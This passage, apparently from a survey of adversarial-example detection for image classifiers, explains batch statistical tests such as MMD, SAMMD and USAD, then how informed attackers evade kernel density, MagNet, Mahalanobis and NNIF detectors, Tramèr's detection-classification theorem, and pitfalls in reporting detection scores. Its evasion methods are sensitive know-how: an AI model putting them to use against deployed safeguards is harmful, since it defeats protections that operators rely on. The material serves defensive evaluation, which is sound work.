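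They addressed the second point with experiments on MNIST, a collection of Android apps, and blood samples from cancer patients and healthy people. They called a batch size sufficient only if the test flagged the adversarial batch in all 200 trials.

| Attack | MNIST | Android apps | Blood samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| JSMA | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Attack on a support vector machine | 10 | 10 | not tested |
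| Attack on a decision tree | more than 500 | 50 | 50 |

In the MNIST column, larger perturbations are mostly easier to detect. FGSM could change each pixel by up to 0.275, about 70 steps on the 8-bit scale, while the decision-tree attack changed one pixel on average and went undetected even in batches of 500. The results for Android apps overstate how well the test works, because each app feature is either 0 or 1 and two of the attacks produce values in between.

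Grosse and colleagues also tried testing each class separately, which cut the batch needed to detect JSMA on MNIST from 100 inputs to 50. Their text and table are inconsistent about whether to group the inputs by original or predicted label. This matters because a defender knows only the predicted label.

The test also responds to changes that aren't attacks. In sets of 1,000 MNIST images, MMD was 0.105 for unaltered images, 0.140 for JSMA and 0.603 for FGSM with a budget of 0.275. It was 0.306 for mirrored digits and 1.021 for blurred ones, so a slightly out-of-focus camera could trigger the test more easily than an attack.

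Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner ran the same test against their own attack. The test missed a set of 100 adversarial MNIST images and a set made from all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples at all.

The CIFAR-10 result is less surprising given how small the perturbations were. If pixel intensities have a standard deviation of about 0.25, two random CIFAR-10 images are typically about 20 apart in L2 distance. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations had an average length of 0.169, under 1% of that. Moving every image by so little barely changes the pairwise similarities from which the test computes MMD.

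### Was the kernel at fault?

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) repeated the Gaussian-kernel test on CIFAR-10 in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, and it failed again. They attributed the failure to how earlier researchers had set up the test. A Gaussian kernel on pixels treats all differences alike instead of focusing on those that attacks produce, and nobody had tuned its bandwidth. The permutation test also assumes that inputs are independent, which adversarial examples may not be.

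Their replacement, SAMMD, measures similarity mainly in the classifier's embedding:

$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\epsilon_0)\,s(x,y) + \epsilon_0\big]\,q(x,y)$$

Here $s$ is a Gaussian kernel on the embeddings, $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and $\epsilon_0$ is a small constant that keeps the combined kernel sensitive to every kind of difference. SAMMD splits the data in half. It uses one half to tune $\epsilon_0$ and the two bandwidths to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which approximately maximises the chance of detection. It runs the test on the other half.

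The evidence for dependence is modest. Gao and colleagues used a standard dependence score that is zero for independent data. The score was about 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ for benign images and 1% to 14% higher for two kinds of adversarial set, one made by attacking the classifier's own training images and the other containing four attacked versions of each image. The largest increases occurred at the largest perturbations.

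To correct for dependence, SAMMD replaces shuffling with a "wild bootstrap", which multiplies each input's contribution by a random weight. The weights form a sequence

$$W_t = e^{-1/l}\,W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-e^{-2/l}}\;\eta_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is fresh random noise and a larger $l$ makes neighbouring weights more alike. Gao and colleagues chose $l = 0.2$, because it brought the false alarm rate on benign images closest to 5%. At that setting, consecutive weights have a correlation of $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, so the correction does very little about dependence between neighbouring inputs. The false alarm rate was close to its target, at 5.3% on SVHN and 4.9% on Tiny ImageNet.

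Dependence makes a test flag too many batches, so it can't explain why the earlier test missed attacks. The kernel is a much better explanation, and SAMMD did detect attacks that the earlier test missed. In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022), SAMMD caught every batch of 30 PGD images on CIFAR-10, although it needed another 30 to tune the kernel.

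But Gao and colleagues did not test perturbations as small as Carlini and Wagner's. Their budgets let each input value change by at most 6/255 to 20/255. An attack that uses the full smallest budget has an L2 length of 1.30, nearly eight times Carlini and Wagner's average. Gao and colleagues' results show that a better kernel makes a batch test work against ordinary attacks, but they don't show that it would have detected those 10,000 images.

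### Expected perturbation scores

MMD can also be used on a batch of one. *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes EPS-AD, which uses MMD to compare a single input with a set of benign ones. EPS-AD first replaces each image with a vector derived from its "score", the gradient of the log probability density with respect to the image. (This is different from a detection score.) The gradient points towards more typical images and tends to be longer for unusual ones. A diffusion model can estimate it because removing noise from an image requires finding the direction back to the data.

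The gradient at any single noise level is unreliable, since its length overlaps heavily between benign and adversarial images. EPS-AD therefore adds noise at many levels and averages the results:

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim U(0,T)}\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of images after noise has been added up to level $t$. With one new input, the first term of MMD² depends only on the reference set, and for a Gaussian kernel the second is always 1. The only part that varies is the average similarity between the new input's vector and the benign ones. EPS-AD is then a kernel density detector like Feinman and colleagues', with a diffusion model's gradients in place of the classifier's embedding.

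With a budget of 4/255, the detector's AUC was at least 99.9% against all seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and rounded to 100% against all seven on ImageNet. The vector's direction matters as well as its length. A version that used only the length had an AUC of 71.7% on ImageNet against the basic iterative method with an L2 budget. The full version's AUC was also at least 99.9% against all seven attacks when the ImageNet attacks were made using a different network. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates* reported a lower average AUC, below 94%, against its own attacks from other networks at the same budget.

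Zhang and colleagues prove that an attack shifts $S(x)$, assuming that benign data follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. Under that assumption, however, the gradient is just a rescaled copy of the input, so the shift is no easier to detect than in the pixels. The method more likely works because real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The gradient magnifies movement in the directions with little variation, much as Mahalanobis distance does, and these directions lead off the data manifold.

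### USAD

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) return to real batches in *USAD*. They argue that MMD mostly responds to a shift in the average position of the data, and that with few inputs it can miss a change in how the data are spread. In the one-number example, a batch of −3, 0, 3 and 6 would have the same average as the benign values but three times the spacing. The estimate of MMD² would be −0.09, which gives no sign of a difference.

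USAD (Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection) combines two other statistics. Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how spread out the two sets' embeddings are. For a Gaussian kernel, a set's spread is 1 minus the average similarity between two different members, and VD is the squared difference between the two spreads. In the example, the spread is 0.65 for the benign values and 0.99 for the batch.

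Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) measures how an input's embedding reacts to noise. It makes 200 noisy copies of each input and computes the covariance matrix of their embeddings. It then uses MMD to compare the two sets of matrices. An adversarial example close to a decision boundary should react differently from a typical benign image.

USAD puts the two statistics in a vector $T$ and computes $T^\top \Sigma^{-1} T$, where $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together across benign batches. A permutation test sets the threshold. The table gives the share of adversarial CIFAR-10 batches flagged at the 5% level, for PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255. MMD-DUAL is a recent test that combines several kernels.

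| Test | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 30 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 65.0% | 83.2% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| PCD alone | 48.6% | 82.8% | 95.8% | 100% |
| VD alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

VD provides all the detection power here, and adding PCD can reduce it. When 80% of a batch of 50 was benign, VD flagged 77.8% of batches, while USAD, which combines the two, flagged 35.0%. The reason to combine them is that VD is easy to evade. When attackers optimised their inputs to defeat the test, VD flagged 18.6% of batches of ten and USAD flagged 81.8%.

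Small perturbations remain difficult to detect. In a separate comparison, VD caught 45.3% of batches of 50 CW images. USAD caught 44.8% when the attacker adapted CW to evade it, using perturbations with an average L2 length of only 0.072.

### When few of the inputs are adversarial

Most of these tests use batches in which every input is adversarial, but real traffic would be mostly benign. If one input in ten is adversarial, the shift in the batch average is a tenth as large, and the batch has to be about 100 times as large to provide the same evidence.

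Zhou and colleagues measured USAD's detection rate at low adversarial shares, using PGD with the larger budget of 8/255 and 100 benign reference images:

| Adversarial share | 50 inputs | 100 inputs | 200 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 83.9% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 1% | none present | 8.9% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

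At 2% and below, the test flags little more than the 5% of batches it would flag if every input were benign. Larger batches help little, probably because the reference set stays at 100 images. The error in comparing two averages depends on the size of both sets, so increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 reduces it by only about 40%. A defender with more benign reference images would likely do better than the table shows.

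Attackers can also make adversarial inputs look more ordinary as a group. Kaya and colleagues did this by matching the distributions of adversarial and benign inputs inside the classifier. Batch detectors that examined the network layer by layer then performed poorly unless they had more than 1,000 adversarial inputs.

### Using a batch alarm

A flagged batch contains something unusual, but the test doesn't identify which inputs are responsible. Grosse and colleagues compare the test to an intrusion detection system that reveals an attack without locating it. To find individual adversarial examples, they retrained the classifier with an extra output class, which loses the advantage of leaving the classifier unchanged.

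For some decisions, a batch is the right unit to test. Gao and colleagues describe a company that buys labelled images from several annotators, one of whom may be working for a competitor and slipping in adversarial examples. To decide which annotators to trust, the company can test each one's images as a batch. A customer choosing between rival classifiers could check test data in the same way, in case a provider has planted adversarial images that its own model was trained on.

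Zhou and colleagues propose running USAD on successive windows of queries to a deployed classifier. After an alarm, the service could slow traffic from the source, switch on a defense that takes more computation or send the queries to a person. The false alarm rate has to suit the number of tests, since a service that checks 1,000 benign windows a day at the 5% level would get about 50 false alarms. To get about one a day, it would have to test at the 0.1% level, which requires at least 999 random divisions per test and misses more attacks.

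The reference images must also resemble current benign traffic. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to imitate CIFAR-10, PCD wrongly flagged 7.8% of batches and VD 9.8%, instead of the intended 5%. With thresholds raised until each detector flagged only 1% of those batches, both still detected over 99% of PGD batches. Setting those thresholds requires examples of the benign change in advance, and a bigger change, such as a new camera, could require a much higher threshold.

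After USAD flags a window, it can rank the inputs by how much each contributed to VD and PCD, so a reviewer knows where to start. The 5% guarantee applies only to the batch, however, and a high rank does not prove that an input is adversarial.

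## Do these detectors hold when the attacker knows about them?

Most of these detectors fail when the attacker knows about them. Informed attackers have evaded kernel density, MagNet and Mahalanobis distance detectors, often with perturbations only moderately larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. NNIF passed a test by its own designers, but the test was weak. A 2022 theorem helps explain these failures, because a detector that stopped every small perturbation would imply a classifier far more robust than any that existed at the time.

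### Why a differentiable score gives little protection

A score such as reconstruction error or kernel density changes smoothly with the input, so it has a gradient, as the classifier's loss does. An attacker who knows about the detector can use this gradient to find small pixel changes that make the image look more ordinary, and so search for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. The detector then protects the classifier only if no such image exists near the original.

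Such images usually exist because there are so many directions in which to change an image. Close to the original, both the wrong class's lead and the detection score change roughly in proportion to the perturbation. Let $g$ be the gradient of the lead, $h$ the gradient of the score and $\theta$ the angle between them. The shortest perturbation that raises the lead by $m$ has length $m/\|g\|$. The shortest one that does so without raising the score has length

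$$\frac{m}{\|g\|\,\sin\theta}$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, evading the detector doesn't require a longer perturbation. At 60° the perturbation has to be 15% longer, and at 30° it has to be twice as long. The detector makes the attack impractical only if the gradients point in almost the same direction. Each score rules out one of the 3,072 directions in a CIFAR-10 image, so even 100 scores would leave 2,972. Real networks aren't linear, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests why informed attacks tend to need larger perturbations instead of failing.

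A detector that measures distance in the embedding is still vulnerable to an attacker who knows about it. The attacker has to change the input's embedding, but has some control over where it ends up.

Meng and Chen argue more generally that a classifier with a detector or reformer in front of it is just another classifier. Unless it is perfect, some images will fool it, and an attacker who has all its parameters can look for them with the methods that worked on the undefended classifier. When they ran the CW attack with access to MagNet's reformer, every adversarial example it produced fooled the reformer.

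### Kernel density on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detectors they studied. Five gave no extra protection against an attacker with perfect knowledge, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

The kernel density detector made attacks on MNIST noticeably harder, raising the average L2 distortion from 2.05 to 3.81. Spread evenly over the image, a distortion of 3.81 changes every pixel by about 35 steps on the 8-bit scale. Carlini and Wagner thought people might begin to notice distortion of this size. They did not need an informed attack on CIFAR-10, because the detector already failed there against an attacker who was unaware of it.

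Keeping the detector's data secret didn't help. In one test, the defender estimated the density from 95% of the training images and the attacker from the other 5%, and the attack still succeeded with the same distortion. Presumably two samples of the same classes have similar densities, so an attacker can estimate the defender's score without seeing it.

The table compares the cost of evading four detectors. The baselines differ because the classifiers do.

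| Detector | Dataset | Mean L2 without detector | Mean L2 with detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Separate network trained on adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Network reading an early hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |

A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is safe. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed on 60% of images against the detector that measures how much the output varies when random units are switched off. It failed because its objective was poorly chosen, and they beat the detector after changing it. They warn that the most obvious objective often makes a detector look much stronger than it is.

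### MagNet and the random choice of autoencoder

Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet could withstand an attacker who knew its parameters. They proposed making the parameters unpredictable by training many autoencoders and picking one at random for each session, or even for each image. They took this idea from cryptography, where a cipher can be public as long as its key is secret.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders, trained with a penalty for resembling one another. The CW attack could handle only one network at a time, so they removed MagNet's detectors and used the autoencoders only as reformers. They then attacked each autoencoder in turn, with confidence set to 0.

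Accuracy was at most 0.1% when the defender used the autoencoder that the attacker had targeted, and between 90.5% and 94.1% with any of the other seven. Choosing among the eight at random gave an accuracy between 80.3% and 81.7%, depending on which one the attacker had targeted.

The figure of about 81% is the average of seven results near 93% and one near zero. It shows that an attack on one autoencoder rarely works on another, but not whether an attacker could fool all of them at once, which Meng and Chen assumed would become harder as the collection grew.

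In their paper on MagNet, Carlini and Wagner attacked the defense knowing how it worked but without access to its parameters. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and created images that fooled all of them. These images also fooled MagNet's separately trained autoencoders, defeating both the detectors and the reformer in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

The comparison with cryptography fails because autoencoders trained for the same task evidently share many weaknesses, whereas knowing 32 secret keys reveals nothing about a 33rd. On CIFAR-10, the attack increased the average distortion from 0.30 to 0.45. Spread evenly across the image, that is a change of about two 8-bit steps in each color value instead of one and a half.

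Choosing an autoencoder at random would give limited protection even if attacks on one never worked on another. Suppose the defender randomly picks one of eight autoencoders for each query, and an image fools only one of them. An attacker who submits the image ten times has a 74% chance of getting it through at least once.

Carlini and Wagner also defeated APE-GAN, which uses a generative network to remove perturbations. Their attack made the network enlarge the perturbations instead. The adversarial images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the network's reconstructions were 5.8 away.

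### Mahalanobis distance and LID

Lee and colleagues concluded from their test that Mahalanobis distance was robust to an attacker with full access to the detector. But the test used "garbage images", which they made by minimising the distance to a chosen class without requiring the image to stay close to an original photograph. The test therefore didn't measure how easily a slightly altered photograph could evade the detector.

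Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, attacked Mahalanobis distance with images changed so much that people can hardly recognise them, although the classifier keeps the original label. In a trial with five participants, people identified only 9% of such CIFAR-10 images when the change had an L2 norm of 12. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, Mahalanobis distance caught all of these images when the attacker ignored the detector and none when the attacker accounted for it.

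Evading the detector increased the average L2 length of the perturbation only from 12.02 to 12.05, and the classifier's label stayed the same on every image. The detection rate of a second detector, fitted to separate data, also fell from 100% to 0%, so an attacker would need to know only the type of detector. The same happened when each class had its own covariance matrix, and when the detector was applied to a different layer.

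These inputs may be easier to disguise than ordinary adversarial examples. The classifier's label doesn't have to change, so the embedding can stay in its original cluster, and a perturbation of length 12 gives the attacker a lot of freedom. Borji's result shows that an attacker can control the Mahalanobis distance, but not how much larger an ordinary adversarial perturbation would have to be.

LID also withstood an attack that its designers, Ma and colleagues, built to lower the LID score at one layer. They ran it on 1,000 images from each dataset, and it failed to find a valid adversarial example for 100% of the MNIST images, 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the SVHN images. A version of the detector that used every layer caught the attack every time.

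*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) then found that LID could not detect high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker was unaware of it. (The paper adds that Ma and colleagues had not intended LID as a defense.) The designers' informed attack was therefore less effective than one that ignored the detector. A well-designed informed attack should never do worse, because an informed attacker can always ignore the detector too.

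### How Cohen and colleagues tested NNIF

Cohen and colleagues tested NNIF against an attacker who knew everything except the parameters of its logistic regression. They added to the CW attack the goal of keeping the image's embedding close to certain helpful training images. The table shows how often each attack changed the label without a detector, and how accurately NNIF distinguished benign from adversarial images using only the embedding.

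| Dataset | Labels changed, ordinary CW | Labels changed, informed CW | NNIF accuracy, ordinary CW | NNIF accuracy, informed CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 86.3% | 91.95% | 90.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.9% | 99.1% | 85.42% | 91.15% |
| SVHN | 95.7% | 46.0% | 94.65% | 75.21% |

Cohen and colleagues conclude that NNIF is robust to informed attackers. The CIFAR-10 result seems to support them, since accuracy fell by only about one point, but on SVHN it fell by 19 points. They suggest the SVHN drop occurred because the informed attack changed fewer than half of the labels, leaving only the hardest images in the test. Even if they are right, NNIF did poorly on those images, and a real attacker could use the ordinary attack wherever the informed one failed.

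The attack's main flaw is its choice of training images. It kept the embedding close to the images most helpful to the original, correctly labelled picture, but NNIF chooses helpful images using the predicted label. If a truck is misclassified as a cat, NNIF measures its distance to helpful cat images, while the attack pulled it towards helpful truck images.

That pull also makes the attack harder, because an image kept close to trucks is harder to get classified as a cat. This may be why the informed attack changed so few labels on SVHN. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack should ideally have used the adversarial image's neighbours, but they considered this infeasible because a nearest-neighbour search has no gradient.

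The attack also targeted only the distances to helpful images, which are one of NNIF's four kinds of feature. On CIFAR-100, NNIF's accuracy rose by almost six points under the informed attack. As with LID, this rise is a sign that the attack was poorly targeted. When Cohen and colleagues limited the detector to the targeted distances, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 74.09% to 65.48%.

The NNIF paper argues that using ranks makes the detector harder to attack, since a rank has no gradient. However, an image's ranks depend entirely on its distances to the training images, so an attacker who controls the distances also controls the ranks.

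NNIF may have had the further advantage of being trained on the same informed attack it was tested against. Cohen and colleagues report how often this attack succeeded on the held-out images they normally use to train the detector, and they may have retrained NNIF on the attacked versions of those images. Such retraining could also help explain the rise on CIFAR-100.

Cohen and colleagues worry that an attacker might obtain the logistic regression's parameters, and suggest using a single threshold on the distances to helpful images instead. This would leave fewer parameters to steal, but the attacker would have only one quantity to control. Keeping MagNet's parameters hidden also did not protect it from attack.

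There is no known independent test of NNIF against an informed attacker. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) still lists it among the state-of-the-art detectors. The closest evidence is for gradient similarity, a related method that needs less computation. A simple version of it did little better than guessing against informed attackers on two CIFAR-10 classes. NNIF's main protection may be the amount of computation it requires, since an attacker would have to estimate influence repeatedly while searching for an image. That would slow an attack, but the defender also has to do similar computation for every input.

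### Tramèr's theorem

Testing detectors one at a time can't show whether the next one will fail, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves a result that applies to all of them.

A classifier with a detector is robust on an image at distance $\varepsilon$ if it accepts the original image and labels it correctly, and either flags or correctly labels every input within $\varepsilon$ of the original. A classifier whose detector flags every input is not robust, because it doesn't accept the original image.

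The theorem states that if a classifier with a detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on some share of images, one can build a classifier without a detector that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ on at least the same share. The new classifier has to label every input, and it does so as follows:

1. It runs the original classifier and detector on the input. If the detector accepts the input, it returns the classifier's label.
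2. If the detector flags the input, it searches everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of the input for something that the detector accepts, and returns the label of whatever it finds.
3. If it finds nothing, it guesses.

To prove the theorem, take an image $x$ on which the original system is robust at $\varepsilon$, and let an attacker move it to some $\hat{x}$ no more than $\varepsilon/2$ away. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label is correct, because the original system never accepts a mislabelled input this close to $x$. If the detector flags $\hat{x}$, the search is certain to find something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may return some other accepted input $x'$, but the triangle inequality gives

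$$d(x,x') \;\le\; d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \;\le\; \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \;=\; \varepsilon$$

So $x'$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and its label must be correct too. The new classifier therefore labels $\hat{x}$ correctly wherever the attacker moved it. The argument holds for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms.

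Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect one or two wrong bits, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one wrong bit, by choosing the nearer valid message. For both codes and classifiers, detection works at up to twice the distance that correction does.

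The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector flags an input if the classifier gives a different label to anything within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. But this detector rejects many benign images. If the classifier is robust on 79% of images, the detector is guaranteed to accept and correctly label only those 79%, even when nobody is attacking.

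### Using the theorem to check a claim

Suppose a paper claims that its new CIFAR-10 detector achieves 90% robust accuracy against L-infinity perturbations of 8/255. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr was writing, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. The claim is therefore stronger than it may sound to the many people who assume that detecting an attack is easier than labelling the image correctly.

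The best classifiers have improved since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 is 93.6% accurate on benign images and 75.28% accurate under attack at 8/255. Its accuracy at 4/255 must lie between these figures, and a straight line between them would put it at about 84%. A claim of 90% would therefore probably still be an advance, though a smaller one than in 2022. (The comparison is a little loose, because the ranking includes classifiers trained on extra data.)

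This test would have cast doubt on MagNet's 2017 results. On CIFAR-10, MagNet was 86.8% accurate on benign images and rejected or correctly labelled 100% of FGSM images with a budget of 0.05. If it had done as well against every attack of that size, the theorem would imply a classifier with 86.8% robust accuracy at 0.025, or about 6/255. The best classifier in 2022 had lower robust accuracy than that even at the smaller budget of 4/255.

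### Twelve of fourteen detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Most had not reported robust accuracy directly, so Tramèr estimated it from the false positive rate, the false negative rate (the share of adversarial examples missed) and the classifier's ordinary error rate:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\ge\; 1 - (\text{false positives} + \text{false negatives} + \text{classifier error})$$

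This estimate is cautious, because one image can count towards more than one kind of error. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the result still implied a classifier more robust than any then known. Four of the 12 are the detectors from teams led by Grosse, Feinman, Ma and Lee. The other eight came from Hendrycks and Gimpel, from Ma and Liu, and from teams led by Xu, Li, Miller, Yu, Yin and Raghuram. The two exceptions came from teams led by Roth and Jha.

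| Detector | Dataset | Perturbation size | Robust accuracy implied for the detector | Best classifier at half the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | L-infinity, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
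| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha | ImageNet | L-infinity, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

The result for Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector is still implausible. It implies 81% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 10/255, while the best classifier in Bunzel's survey reaches only 75.28% at the smaller size of 8/255.

Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, which were not adapted to the detector. Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case, which is a stronger claim than some of the papers made. A detector can catch 95% of the images from a fixed attack and still fail against an attacker who knows about it. Later attacks defeated many of the detectors on the list.

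The theorem can also help show that an informed attack was weak. Raghuram's team tested their detector against informed attackers on MNIST and reported that it missed at most 5% of perturbations with an L2 length of up to 8.9, while flagging at most 20% of benign images. But 8.9 is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could replace a 3 with an ordinary 8, which no detector should flag, but the team's attack evidently didn't find such replacements.

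NNIF is not among the 14, and its published results don't allow the same check. Most are AUCs, which don't give the false positive and false negative rates at a single threshold. The accuracies from the informed test can't be used for it either, because the CW attack has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation.

The factor of two also appears in certified defenses, which come with a proof that no perturbation below a given size can succeed. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The best certified detector was robust on 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The detectors thus achieved nearly the same robustness as the classifiers at twice the perturbation size, a gain no larger than the theorem would suggest.

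### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers every possible perturbation within a given distance, so it doesn't rule out a detector that only has to stop attackers who are unaware of it. NNIF's high AUCs against ordinary CW and DeepFool attacks therefore don't imply a breakthrough in classification. The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches, because a patch is usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, and that measure doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

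It is harder to say whether the new classifier's slowness matters. With 8-bit CIFAR-10 images and a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to nine values, which gives about $10^{2931}$ images to check. If robust classification is difficult mainly because it takes too much computation, a fast and robust detector could exist even if no fast classifier matched it, and the 12 results would be less implausible than they look.

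Tramèr doesn't claim to know whether data or computation limits robust classification, but thinks data is more likely. In one artificial problem, researchers have proved that robust classification requires more training examples than ordinary classification, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on adversarial examples can become 100% robust on their training images and still fail on new ones, which also suggests too little data. However, cryptographers have constructed artificial problems where a robust classifier exists but takes too much computation to learn, and the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient detector for those problems.

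Under the theorem, a detector is broken on an image if an evading input exists nearby, even if finding it would take more computation than any attacker has. A detector could in principle still be secure because evading inputs are too hard to find, much as a cipher is secure because its key is too hard to find. But ordinary gradient descent found evading inputs for both kernel density and MagNet.

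## How should a reported detection score be read?

A detector's score can vary widely with how it is trained and tested. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector built around CLIP, a model that labels an image by comparing it with written descriptions. The detector matches the image against a fixed set of general phrases and looks for an unusual pattern of matches. Against the CW attack on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 99.6% when it was trained on CW images, 90.4% when it was trained on PGD images, and 78.6% when the attack also tried to evade the detector.

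The choice of error rate, test images and dataset can change a score just as much.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of adversarial examples and wrongly flags 1% of benign inputs. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, a million inputs contain 100 attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 benign inputs, so only 0.9% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share $p$ of inputs is adversarial, $t$ is the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right (the precision) is

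$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Catching all 100 attacks would raise the precision only to 1.0%. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more:

| False positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, since attackers decide how often to attack. But test sets often contain as many adversarial inputs as benign ones, which makes precision look much better than it would be in use. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for a 2% false positive rate and reports precision on such a test set. At that false positive rate, a detector that caught 95% of attacks would have a precision of 98% in the test, but 0.5% if one input in 10,000 were adversarial.

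The number of false alarms also depends on how many decisions a detector makes. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) describes a detector that checks for attacks on a surgical robot and makes 15,850 decisions an hour. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would raise about 158 false alarms an hour.

### Why AUC hides the problem

The AUC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates, and rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range. A detector can therefore have an AUC of 99% and detect no adversarial examples at a 1% false positive rate.

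Two hypothetical detectors each have an AUC of 95%. The first ranks 90% of adversarial examples above every benign input and can't tell the other 10% from benign inputs. The second ranks 5% of benign inputs above every adversarial example and the other 95% below. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches about 90% of attacks and the second catches none.

*Learning to Verify* reports a result close to the second case. Against a CW-style attack on SVHN, its detector had an AUC of 71.5% but caught only 2.4% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate, about half as many as flagging 5% of inputs at random would have caught.

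Accuracy doesn't show how many attacks a detector misses or how many benign inputs it flags. On a test set that is half adversarial, a detector with 60% accuracy might catch a fifth of the attacks with no false alarms, or catch every attack and flag 80% of benign inputs. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommended in 2017 that papers report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, though even 1% is too high for a service that receives few attacks.

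Measuring a low false positive rate takes many benign inputs. A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 images could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. *MechAudit-40* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on language models, allows reporting a true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate only if there are enough benign tests to support it. It also requires any claim about practical use to include the number of false positives per 10,000 benign runs.

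Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, tested a CLIP-based detector on 100,000 benign images and counted 27 false alarms, so the false positive rate is below 0.037% with 95% confidence. The detector caught 99.97% of the successful PGD attacks, but if one image in 10,000 were an attack, only about 27% of its alarms would be correct.

At a similarly strict threshold, an LID detector that Wan and Yang adapted to CLIP caught 22% of the same attacks. They trained it on 256 pairs of benign and attacked images, compared with 8,000 for their own detector. The smaller training set doesn't explain the gap, because their own detector still caught about 99.7% when they trained it on 256 pairs.

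A true positive rate also means little if the threshold doesn't suit the data. With its threshold set to give a 0.5% false positive rate on ImageNet photographs, the LID detector caught 84% of attacks on satellite images but also flagged 57% of benign satellite images. After Wan and Yang reset the threshold using satellite images, it flagged 0.2% of benign images but caught only 29% of attacks.

### Which images researchers count

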